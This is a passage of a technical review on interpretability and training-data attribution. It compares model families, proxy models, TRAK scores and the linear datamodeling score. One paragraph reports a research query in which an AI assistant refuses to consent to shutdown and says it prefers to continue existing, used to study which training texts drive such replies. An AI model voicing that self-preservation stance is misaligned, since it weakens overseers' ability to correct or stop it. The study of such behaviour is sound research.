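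Finally, several runs that differ only in their random seed show how much of a result is chance. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added nine runs at each of five Pythia sizes. They compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training $\kappa$ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is one in four, the two runs chose the same answer about 62% of the time. A proxy that disagrees with its target on a third of such questions may therefore be no worse than a second copy of the target would be.

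Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusual accuracy. Someone with only one of these runs could not have known that its accuracy was unusual. However, each new seed changes both the starting parameters and the batches, so comparing runs cannot separate their effects. The training software also shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so a sequence from one run will generally not recur in another. Comparisons of training-data attribution across these runs should therefore score documents instead of training sequences.

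### The families compared

The table covers the families that researchers are most likely to consider. M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Architecture class | Available besides the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B, ten sizes | Dense | Data in known order, 154 checkpoints per run, ten seeds at five sizes up to 410M |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Dense | Data, code, checkpoints |
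| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Dense | Data, code, checkpoints from every stage |
| OLMoE | 7B, 1B active | Mixture of experts | Data, code, training logs |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Dense | Gemma Scope SAEs |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B, five sizes | Dense | Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and transcoders |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 32B; 30B and 235B | Dense; the last two are mixtures of experts | Transcoders for dense sizes up to 14B |
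| Qwen3.5 | Up to 397B, 17B active | Hybrid; the largest is also a mixture of experts | No training data |
| Granite 4.0-H | 3B; 7B and 32B | Hybrid; the last two are also mixtures of experts | No training data |
| Mamba | 130M to 2.8B, five sizes | Recurrent only | Data (the Pile) |

Pythia, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, remains the most complete choice for studying pretraining data. Biderman and colleagues provide a tool that rebuilds the exact batch for each training step, and they trained a second model of each size on data with near-duplicates removed. But the Pythia models are old and were trained on about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, compared with several trillion for the recent OLMo models.

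The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are closer to current practice, and they also have checkpoints from after pretraining. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how post-training affects language varieties, lists separate OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after the final stage. A researcher can use these to find the stage at which a behaviour first appeared, then search that stage's data for the cause. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) uses OLMo-2-7B pretraining checkpoints taken between 80 billion and 3.9 trillion tokens.

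Pythia and the original Mamba models (2023) are a useful pair of families for comparing architecture classes. Gu and Dao trained Mamba on the Pile, the same collection that Biderman and colleagues used for Pythia, with the same tokenizer and about the same number of tokens. Pythia and Mamba models of similar size therefore differ mainly, though not only, in how they move information between tokens.

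The other pair is OLMo 2 and *OLMoE* (2024). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that they have the same pretraining data. They are hard to match by size, because OLMo 2 7B has about as many total parameters as OLMoE but uses about seven times as many per token. OLMo 2 1B matches OLMoE on active parameters but has only a seventh as many in total. Comparing OLMoE with both dense models would be more informative than comparing it with either alone.

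Gemma and Qwen3 are attractive for studying circuits because tools for identifying their features already exist. Google trained Gemma Scope SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Hanna and Ameisen used the Qwen3 transcoders to study circuits. Neither family's pretraining data is public, so researchers cannot trace a circuit back to the documents that produced it.

### Why a family is rarely a controlled series

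Researchers often treat the members of a family as one model at several sizes. Pythia comes close to this because Biderman and colleagues trained every size on the same data, in the same order and with the same batch size, even where they expected the choice to hurt smaller models. But the number of layers does not rise steadily with size. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, while the 1B model has 16. Anyone claiming that some computation moves to later layers as models grow would have to account for that dip.

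Parameter counts can also be misleading. Only 19 million of the smallest original model's 70 million parameters lie outside its embedding matrices, compared with 11.3 billion of 12 billion in the largest. Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without embeddings for this reason. A developer can keep either the number of training tokens or the number of tokens per parameter constant across model sizes, but not both. These models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had over 4,000 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25.

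OLMo 2 is a less controlled series, as the settings that Walsh and colleagues report for its three main sizes show.

| | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 40 | 64 |
| Query heads / key-value heads | 32 / 32 | 40 / 40 | 40 / 8 |
| Sequences per batch | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Training tokens | 4.05 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 6.6 trillion |
| Runs averaged into the final model | 3 | 4 | 4 |

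Only the 32B model uses grouped-query attention, so if a circuit of attention heads looks different at 32B, the difference may come from the attention mechanism rather than the model's size.

The last row is a problem for training-data attribution. Walsh and colleagues repeated the last stage of each model's training with the data in different orders, then averaged the resulting parameters. No single training run produced the final parameters, so a method that follows training step by step has to follow several runs and account for the averaging.

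Olmo 3 is a similar case. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) added a training stage to teach the models to handle long texts, using 50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B. For the 32B, they also merged two parallel runs of the preceding stage. If the two sizes differ in how they retrieve information from far back in a text, the 32B's extra long-text training could be the cause. The team released checkpoints from before the long-text stage, so researchers can check whether the difference was already there.

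Distillation is probably the most serious confound for training-data attribution. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes it as training a smaller "student" model to mimic a larger "teacher". Google's report on Gemma 2 (2024) explains that the 2B and 9B models learned this way, while the 27B learned from text directly. In ordinary training, the loss on a token is $-\log p_S$ of the word that really came next. A student instead minimises

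$$-\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

over the whole vocabulary, where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $v$. Suppose a researcher deletes a document from the student's data and retrains it. Whatever the teacher learned from that document, or from others like it, still reaches the student through $p_T$. The measured effect of the document on the 9B model would then be smaller than its real effect, and the 27B model would have no such leak.

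Embeddings can differ within a family too. According to Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025), the dense models up to 4B use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, while those from 8B upwards use two separate matrices. Hanna and Ameisen studied models on both sides of this divide. The difference could contribute to differences between their 4B and 8B models, but it cannot explain why their 14B model chose "an" much more reliably than their 8B model, since both have separate matrices. Biderman and colleagues used separate matrices at every size because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

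Differences between families are larger, even between dense ones. In a Pythia block, the attention and feed-forward layers work side by side on the same input,

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h) + \mathrm{MLP}(h)$$

In each block of Pythia, the attention and feed-forward layers read the same input (leaving out normalisation). In most other transformers, the feed-forward layer comes second and can use the attention layer's output. A circuit with an attention step followed by a feed-forward step can therefore fit into one block of Llama but needs two in Pythia.

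*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes another difference between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 and the older models GPT-2 and Pythia. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 normalise the output of the attention layer, while the older models normalise its input. The scale of the normalised output depends on all the heads together, so switching off one head also changes how much the others add to the residual stream. Pythia adds the heads' outputs without rescaling them. The same ablation therefore measures slightly different things in the two families.

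### The models that attribution papers use

No published count covers attribution research specifically. The closest is *Modelpedia* (2026), which used a language model to extract 1,026 findings from papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Most findings come from studying a single model, and among language models the Llama, GPT and Mistral families dominate. The catalogue covers all kinds of research on existing models, including vision models. It may also exaggerate the share of well-known families, because it selected papers partly by whether the abstract or the reviews named a model from one of them.

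The ten papers below are a non-random sample of attribution research from 2025 and 2026. Seven already appear above, and the other three study internal components. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines how models count the characters in a word. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of how models choose between a known fact and a false statement in the prompt. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for SAE features associated with errors. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, is the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found the planned rhymes.

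| Paper | Traces outputs to | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | Training data | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Schoenegger and Roth | Training data | Seven fine-tuned models from three families, including Qwen |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Circuits | An 18-layer research model, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Circuits | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Kamath and colleagues | Circuits | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
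| Hanna and Ameisen | Circuits | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B |
| Draye and colleagues | Circuits | GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B |
| *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* | Components | GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* | Components | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | SAE features | GPT-2 small |

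Every open-weight model that the table names individually is a dense transformer, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. In the tally of Raschka's gallery, few of the open-weight models released in 2026 are dense transformers, and none of the large ones are. Ten papers are too few to give a reliable percentage, and a deliberate search would find attribution work on other classes of model. But the choice of papers is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the models studied and the models released. Barez and colleagues, drawing on a much larger literature, also conclude that researchers developed and tested their methods mostly on transformers.

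The papers vary in how widely they claim their results apply. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* is unusually strict. It states that it covers one model, one SAE, one layer and one task, and that its empirical findings do not generalise on their own.

### Why small dense models remain popular

The most obvious reason to study smaller models is memory. The experiments in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* ran on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model in that study takes up about 18 GB, while Qwen3.5-397B would need about 794 GB, or 17 such cards, to load. Its mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation for each token but does little to reduce the memory needed, because the router may select any of the experts for the next token.

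Feature tools add to the compute and storage a study needs. The transcoder that Draye and colleagues trained for Llama-3.2-1B has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, and features from each layer write to that layer and all later ones. This requires $16 \times 17 / 2 = 136$ decoder matrices, each with 65,536 × 2,048 entries. Together with the encoders, the transcoder has about 20 billion parameters, compared with about one billion in the model itself. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and the stored activations would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression. The team believes it was the first to train such a transcoder with open-source code for a model of that size.

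Retraining is the expensive step in training-data attribution. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that developing Olmo 3 32B once, including post-training, would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. At that price, checking attribution scores against retraining is practical only for small models or for fine-tuning.

Software and open data also favor the same choice. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* and *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* both use TransformerLens, a library that gives access to a model's internal activations. Researchers who choose a model the library supports can start immediately. Among the non-dense families compared above, only OLMoE and Mamba have public pretraining data.

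Researchers also have a scientific reason to use old models, which is to compare their results with earlier work. To check an old result, a researcher has to repeat it on the old model before trying a new one, as *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* does with GPT-2 small and Pythia. Old models therefore stay useful as reference points long after people stop deploying them. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) still includes GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and two of the smaller Pythia models.

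*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of whether models can learn languages with unnatural grammar, offers a bolder defence. It compares GPT-2 small to the white mouse in medical research, as a small and controllable subject whose results researchers then generalise. The argument is partly convincing, because a very large model might learn an unnatural grammar by memorising it, which would hide the preference the study is meant to detect. The paper is less convincing when it claims that results on GPT-2 small transfer easily to most language models because they share an architecture. The comparison with mice weakens this claim, since many treatments that succeed in mice fail in people, which is why medical researchers run human trials.

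Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) are more careful in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. They say that whether findings transfer depends on universality, meaning whether the same features and circuits recur across models. If they do not, researchers will have to repeat much of the work for each model. Cost, tools and comparability are good reasons to start with a small dense model, but they don't affect whether its features and circuits recur in other models.

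### Developers' studies of their own models

A developer can study its own deployed model instead of a proxy. Anthropic's three circuit studies in the sample trace computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company was selling at the time, so their findings are directly about a deployed model.

Outsiders cannot repeat these studies because they lack the parameters of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the transcoder that Anthropic trained for it. Draye and colleagues note that Anthropic has not released its training framework either. Outsiders can use Anthropic's public library to test the method on open-weight models, but not to test the original findings. *Modelpedia* contains almost no intervention-based findings about closed models. In an intervention, a researcher changes something inside the model and observes the result.

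Outsiders can still check some findings. If an attribution graph implies that the model will fail on a certain kind of prompt, anyone with access to the model can try such prompts. They can no longer do so once the developer withdraws the model, and these tests cannot distinguish between two internal explanations that predict the same answers. Outsiders have more difficulty checking how the published examples were selected. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and only Anthropic can examine the rest.

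Even when researchers study a production model, their findings may not transfer to other deployed models. Claude 3.5 Haiku belongs to the smallest line of Claude models, and is itself a proxy for Anthropic's larger and newer models.

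## Using a proxy model to trace behaviour to training data

Researchers usually have to compute attribution scores on a proxy model to trace a deployed model's behaviour to its training data. Developers choose pretraining data similarly. They train small models on several candidate datasets, then train the large model on the one that worked best. Both practices assume that a change in the training data affects the small and large models similarly. The evidence for this is fairly good for whole datasets when the models differ only moderately in size. It is weaker for single documents and for models with different training settings, and none of the experiments below tested it on mixture-of-experts or hybrid models.

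### Scores from the proxy, checks on the target

The researcher first trains a proxy on the target's training data or picks an existing model trained on it. She then chooses a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of "an" after the accountant prompt, and uses the proxy to score every training example. Finally, she draws random subsets of the training data, trains the target from scratch on each, and checks whether the proxy's scores predict how the behaviour varies among the retrained targets.

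Checking a proxy's scores means retraining the target model dozens of times, which takes too much compute for a deployed model. Researchers therefore run the whole procedure on a target small enough to retrain that often. If the proxy's scores work there, they assume that a proxy will also work for a much larger target.

A common way to compute the scores is TRAK, a close relative of influence functions. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, describe the version they use. For each training example, they take the gradient of the model's output and multiply it by a random matrix, which shortens it from millions of entries to a few thousand. The scores for a query $z$ are then

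$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\Phi^{\top}$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the shortened gradient for the query and each row of $\Phi$ is the shortened gradient of one training example. An example gets a high score if its gradient points in a similar direction to the query's, after a correction for directions that many examples share. The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ plays the role of the Hessian in the influence-function formula. Gradients differ from one training run to the next, so Khaddaj and colleagues average the scores over several trained copies of the model.

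They also estimate how much computation a proxy saves. For a corpus of 80 million sequences, or about 160 billion tokens, training and attributing one copy of a 125-million-parameter model takes about $4.3 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 82 times as many. Training accounts for less than 1% of the smaller model's total, because the model trains on a fraction of the corpus but attribution requires a gradient for every sequence in it.

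### The linear datamodeling score

The usual check on the scores is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It treats the effect of a group of training examples as the sum of their separate effects, which is why the name includes "linear". For a query $z$ and $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data,

$$\mathrm{LDS}(z) = \rho\Big(\big\{f_{S_j}(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau(z)_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

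Here $f_{S_j}(z)$ is the output of the target after training on subset $S_j$, $\tau(z)_i$ is the proxy's score for example $i$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose there are four training documents, A, B, C and D, and the proxy scores them 5, 3, 1 and −2 for the accountant prompt. The researcher trains the target on four subsets of two documents each and records the probability of "an" each time.

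| Subset | Sum of proxy scores | Predicted rank | Probability of "an" in the retrained target | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B, C | 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 |
| A, D | 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 2 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | 0.35 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one for two of the subsets, so the squared differences add up to 2, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4\,(4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

Four subsets are far too few to show that this is a good result. They can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings would give 0.8 or more, so a proxy with meaningless scores would do this well one time in six. Real studies use more subsets and average the LDS over many queries.

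LDS values in practice are also much lower. The highest that Khaddaj and colleagues report for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is about 0.21, even when the attribution scores come from the target's own architecture at full size. They explain this by the imperfection of current attribution methods and by randomness in training, which makes even two models trained on the same subset behave differently. A proxy's LDS therefore means little unless it is compared with the LDS of scores computed on a model just like the target.

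The LDS also evaluates scores against many retrained models rather than one particular model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that this does not suit methods such as TracIn, which explain a single training run. It is also a problem for research on deployed models, because users interact with a model produced by one run. A proxy could accurately predict how models like the target respond to data on average and still be wrong about an oddity of the released model.

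### How much smaller the proxy can be

Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of about 40 to 760 million parameters to see whether the same data helps or hurts at each size. Of their ten training distributions, six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The other four came from automatic methods for selecting web text, one of which was designed to pick the most harmful examples. Each model trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so smaller models also trained on less text. The smallest proxy had about a twentieth of the largest model's parameters and, because it also trained on less text, used about 1/370 of the compute.

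They then measured each model's loss on six test sets and correlated the small models' losses with the large models' across the ten distributions. The correlation was generally high with a proxy that used 175 times less compute. With the smallest proxy, it stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. The paper's main text gives the 175-fold proxy 57 million parameters, but an appendix lists the proxy in the same figure as having 82 million and using only 85 times less compute.

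Some proxies tracked the large model's loss even on tests where the proxies' answers were no better than random guesses. This is possible because loss changes with the probability of the right answer, even when the change is too small to make that answer the model's first choice. Poor accuracy alone is therefore not enough to rule out a proxy.

These correlations are across entire datasets, which differ a lot. A model trained only on Markdown files will probably do badly on stories whatever its size, so results from small and large models can easily match. Attribution requires the effects of single documents to match across model sizes, which is harder to get. On individual test questions, the correlation was high for most of HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but lower for SQuAD.

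Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself on image classifiers, not language models. They computed TRAK scores on networks of different widths and measured the LDS against the widest. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even for proxies 1,000 times smaller than the target. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, it fell sharply only when proxies were more than 1,000 times smaller. These results are encouraging, but the networks differed only in width, and the team used a method designed to keep training settings suitable across widths.

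They came closest to testing attribution in language models with an experiment on data selection. They computed scores on proxies of 125 to 760 million parameters, used them to pick training data, and trained a 760-million-parameter model on the selection. Whichever proxy they used, this model did better than one trained on randomly chosen data on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. But the benefit began to shrink when the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. With image classifiers, the gap could be much larger before the proxy became less useful, which suggests that the image results overstate how well small proxies work for text.

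All of these language models are far smaller than deployed ones. Kimi K3 uses about 137 times as many parameters for each token as the largest of these models has in total.

### Influential documents at different sizes

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger comparison and gives more reason for caution. The researchers applied influence functions to models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For each query, they searched part of the pretraining data for the sequences that most influenced a given answer.

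In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which Hal, a ship's computer, seems lonely as the crew prepares to leave. Another described a man close to death in a desert. Someone who used the small model as a proxy would have attributed the refusal to accidental word matches and missed the stories about wanting to survive.

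The same pattern appeared when Grosse and colleagues gave the models part of a binary search program with its variables renamed A, B and C. A highly influential training sequence for the smallest model just repeated those letters, while one for the largest was a working binary search in another programming language. But for simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's influential sequences often contained the necessary information. A small proxy may therefore be adequate for tracing a simple fact but misleading for a more abstract behaviour.

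The study also tested whether influence crosses languages. It measured how much the ten English sequences with the most influence on an English query influenced the same query in Korean and Turkish. They had almost no influence in the model with 810 million parameters, but their influence grew with each increase in model size. A small proxy would therefore be a bad guide to whether English documents shape a large model's answers in Korean.

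This evidence has weaknesses. The comparisons rest largely on reading the top sequences for selected queries, and nobody retrained a 52-billion-parameter model without those sequences. The team instead checked its estimates against a more local quantity, which is how the parameters would shift if the model's other outputs had to stay nearly the same. The team also used only the feed-forward parameters. It scored all four models on the same answers, some written by a fine-tuned assistant, so the smallest model's scores may be for answers it would never have given. Still, the change was large and appeared across quite different queries.

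The findings do not contradict those of Khaddaj and colleagues, because two models can both do better on a given test when trained on books than on Markdown files, even if they depend on different books. A small proxy is safer for comparing datasets than for identifying the documents behind a particular answer.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more recent, partly successful use of a small proxy. In 2025, Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to its training documents. Removing the most influential 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents cut it by a third but noticeably damaged the model's general performance. The influence scores had flagged toxic passages, but also common function words and odd tokens in harmless text.

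Coalson and colleagues then corrected for these and used the small model to choose about 2% of tokens to penalise during pretraining. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten in models of up to one billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible documents, because they trained the larger models and measured the result. Matlin and colleagues note, however, that all the models trained on the same collection of text, so the experiment does not show whether the selection rule would work on another. Toxic language may also be an easy case for a small proxy, since much of it is visible in the wording.

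### Learning rates and the ranking of datasets

A proxy can differ from its target in training settings as well as size. The developer of a large model usually adjusts the settings to suit the chosen data, while researchers who compare datasets on small models usually keep them fixed to make the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that keeping the settings fixed can lead researchers to choose the wrong dataset for the large model.

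Researchers trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on DCLM, a widely used web dataset, and on a version with more of its repeated text removed. The original dataset gave better loss and benchmark results at one common learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better on both at a slightly higher rate. Each dataset has its own best settings, so comparing them at a single setting can give one an advantage that disappears once the developer tunes the large model.

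Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell$ the loss on the training data and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on held-out text, the step changes the held-out loss by about

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla \ell \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^{\top} H\,\nabla \ell$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the held-out loss. The first term lowers the loss if the training data and the held-out text push the parameters in similar directions. The second, which depends on curvature, usually works against it and grows with the square of the learning rate.

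Changing only the learning rate $\eta$ can reverse which of two datasets is better. Suppose dataset X has a dot product of 1 and a curvature product $\nabla \ell^{\top} H\,\nabla \ell$ of 8, while dataset Y has 0.8 and 2. With $\eta = 0.01$, X lowers the loss by 0.0096 and Y by 0.0079, so X is better. With $\eta = 0.1$, X lowers it by 0.06 and Y by 0.07, so Y is better.

Their remedy is to train the proxy with a learning rate about 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested it on 23 datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. The target models had up to one billion parameters, and their settings were tuned separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75. At small rates it rose above 0.92 for all three proxies, which came from the GPT-2, Pythia and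 OPT families. Even the best of the few datasets that a standard proxy ranked highest could leave the target's loss more than 0.25 above the loss it reached with the best dataset overall.

This is good evidence for using proxy models to rank datasets, and the agreement across three model families suggests that small differences between dense transformers matter little for ranking. The remedy also has theoretical support, but Wang and colleagues prove it only for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network. They tested no models above one billion parameters and mainly studied training that passes over the data once.

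It is less clear that the remedy suits attribution, because a model trained at a tiny learning rate changes little from its starting point and may never acquire the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. But the underlying problem probably affects attribution too, since an LDS measured on targets with one set of training settings may not hold for a target trained with different settings. Developers of closed models rarely publish the settings they used.

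For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to one billion parameters, with three random seeds each. They measured how often the better of two datasets for a small model was also the better one for the largest model. Comparing models at a single size, 150 million parameters, gave the right answer about 80% of the time. Eight methods that fitted a trend through several sizes did no better for the same compute.

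An 80% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, since random guessing would be right half the time. The rate also varies with the test. Small models predicted results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until Magnusson and colleagues used partly trained versions of the target. On some other tests, they improved the predictions by measuring the probability that small models assigned to the right answer instead of counting correct answers. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' finding that a model can be a useful proxy even when its own answers are no better than chance.

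Wang and colleagues object that *DataDecide* used the same settings for every dataset, so its conclusions may hold only for those settings. The objection is fair for a developer who will tune the final model, but it matters less for someone studying how data affects a model with known, fixed settings, which is closer to the aim of attribution. The 80% and the correlation of 0.92 are not directly comparable because the two studies used different datasets, measures and targets.

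### Proxies with a different architecture

Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested proxies whose architecture differed from the target's. Their three small targets were a ResNet-9 that classified images as cats or dogs, a Music Transformer that generated piano music, and a GPT-2 that they trained on 4,656 sequences of Wikipedia text. For each target, they computed TRAK scores on several proxies and measured the LDS against 50 retrained copies of the target. They repeated the test with proxies distilled from the target.

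| Target | Proxy | Parameters relative to target | LDS | LDS after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| ResNet-9 | Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| ResNet-9 | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| ResNet-9 | Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| ResNet-9 | Tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-9 | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
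| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| ResNet-9 | Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same architecture | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
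| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 design with 3.7 million parameters | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

They conclude that it is more important for a proxy to match the target's architecture family than its size. The image results give some support, since the tiny ResNet, with 1.5% of the target's parameters, did much better than several larger proxies from other families.

But the result for ResNet-18 complicates this conclusion. Its LDS is about a third as high as the deeper ResNet-9's, though the two have almost the same number of parameters. It also did worse than a plain convolutional network. Zhang, Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to architecture, although they use "ResNet" as an example of an architecture family, which includes ResNet-18. If they are right, a proxy from the target's family can still do badly because of finer details of its design. The drop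 could also have another cause, such as how well ResNet-18 trained on only 5,000 pictures.

Only the image-classifier test supports the claim that architecture matters more than size, because the language and music tests varied only the proxy's size. The language proxies were all GPT-2-style dense transformers. Size had a clear effect in both the language and music tests. The smallest GPT-2 proxy kept about 62% of the full-size LDS, and the nine-layer Music Transformer kept about 63%, although it was larger than its target.

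The GPT-2 figures also contain some noise. In another experiment in the same paper, scores from a fine-tuned GPT-2 reached an LDS of 0.161 instead of 0.169. The gap between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 is smaller than this difference, so the two are effectively tied.

Distillation brought the proxies' outputs closer to the target's but barely helped with attribution. The attribution scores depend on gradients, and two models that give similar answers can have very different gradients on the same document. A proxy's agreement with its target on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the two learned from the same examples.

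Zhang, Deng and colleagues computed attribution scores on a pretrained GPT-2 before fine-tuning it on the Wikipedia training data. The scores had an LDS of 0.182, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 0.161. TRAK scores from image classifiers with random parameters were also better than chance. These results suggest that much of the LDS reflects general similarities between texts or images, which many networks can pick up, rather than what the target model learned during training. A proxy with a good LDS may therefore not show how training produced the target's behaviour.

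These experiments don't show how well a dense proxy would work for a mixture of experts or a hybrid. It may work poorly for a mixture of experts, because each expert gets gradients only from the tokens the router sends to it. Researchers could test proxies across architectures at small scale by training dense and recurrent models on the same 50 subsets of text and using each kind as a proxy for the other.

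### What remains possible for a closed model

Zhang, Deng and colleagues sort closed target models by whether the architecture is known and whether outsiders have access to the outputs. They judge attribution feasible when the architecture is known and unreliable otherwise. Access to outputs makes little difference, because outsiders can use it only to distil the target into the proxy.

The "known architecture" condition is hard to meet for current products. Google's brief description of Gemini 1.5 Pro as a sparse mixture of experts would count as a known family in Zhang, Deng and colleagues' scheme, but the drop from ResNet-9 to ResNet-18 gives reason to doubt that such a general description is enough.

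Access to the training data is an even bigger obstacle. Zhang, Deng and colleagues assume that the researcher has all of it, and point to laws that require more openness, including the European Union's AI Act. But the Act requires developers to provide only a summary of their training data, and nobody can compute a document's score from a summary. An outsider studying a closed model's pretraining can at most train a proxy on public text and suggest what kinds of document might cause a behaviour, but cannot show that the company used those documents.

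Fine-tuning is more promising, because many companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own data. These customers have the complete fine-tuning set and can compute attribution scores on an open model trained on the same examples. They could also check these scores by paying to fine-tune the closed model on several subsets, provided they can get probabilities from the service or estimate them from many answers. This would measure the proxy's LDS on the closed model, but would reveal nothing about what the closed model learned in pretraining.

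People who publish text can also trace its use without a proxy model. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu et al., 2025), a survey of methods for tracing model outputs, describes methods that place markers in data before training and later look for them in the model's outputs. A detected marker is more direct evidence than an attribution score, but the publisher must add it before training, and it must remain detectable in the outputs afterwards. The method also covers only marked documents, so it can show that a model used a particular source but not which of its sources mattered most.

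### Attribution as a guide to pretraining

If researchers can rarely check scores against a deployed model, they may need another way to judge whether attribution works. Matlin and colleagues propose judging it by its use in pretraining. They argue that attribution should identify the properties that make data useful or harmful, and that developers should turn these into rules for choosing new data. They present this as a position and report no new experiments.

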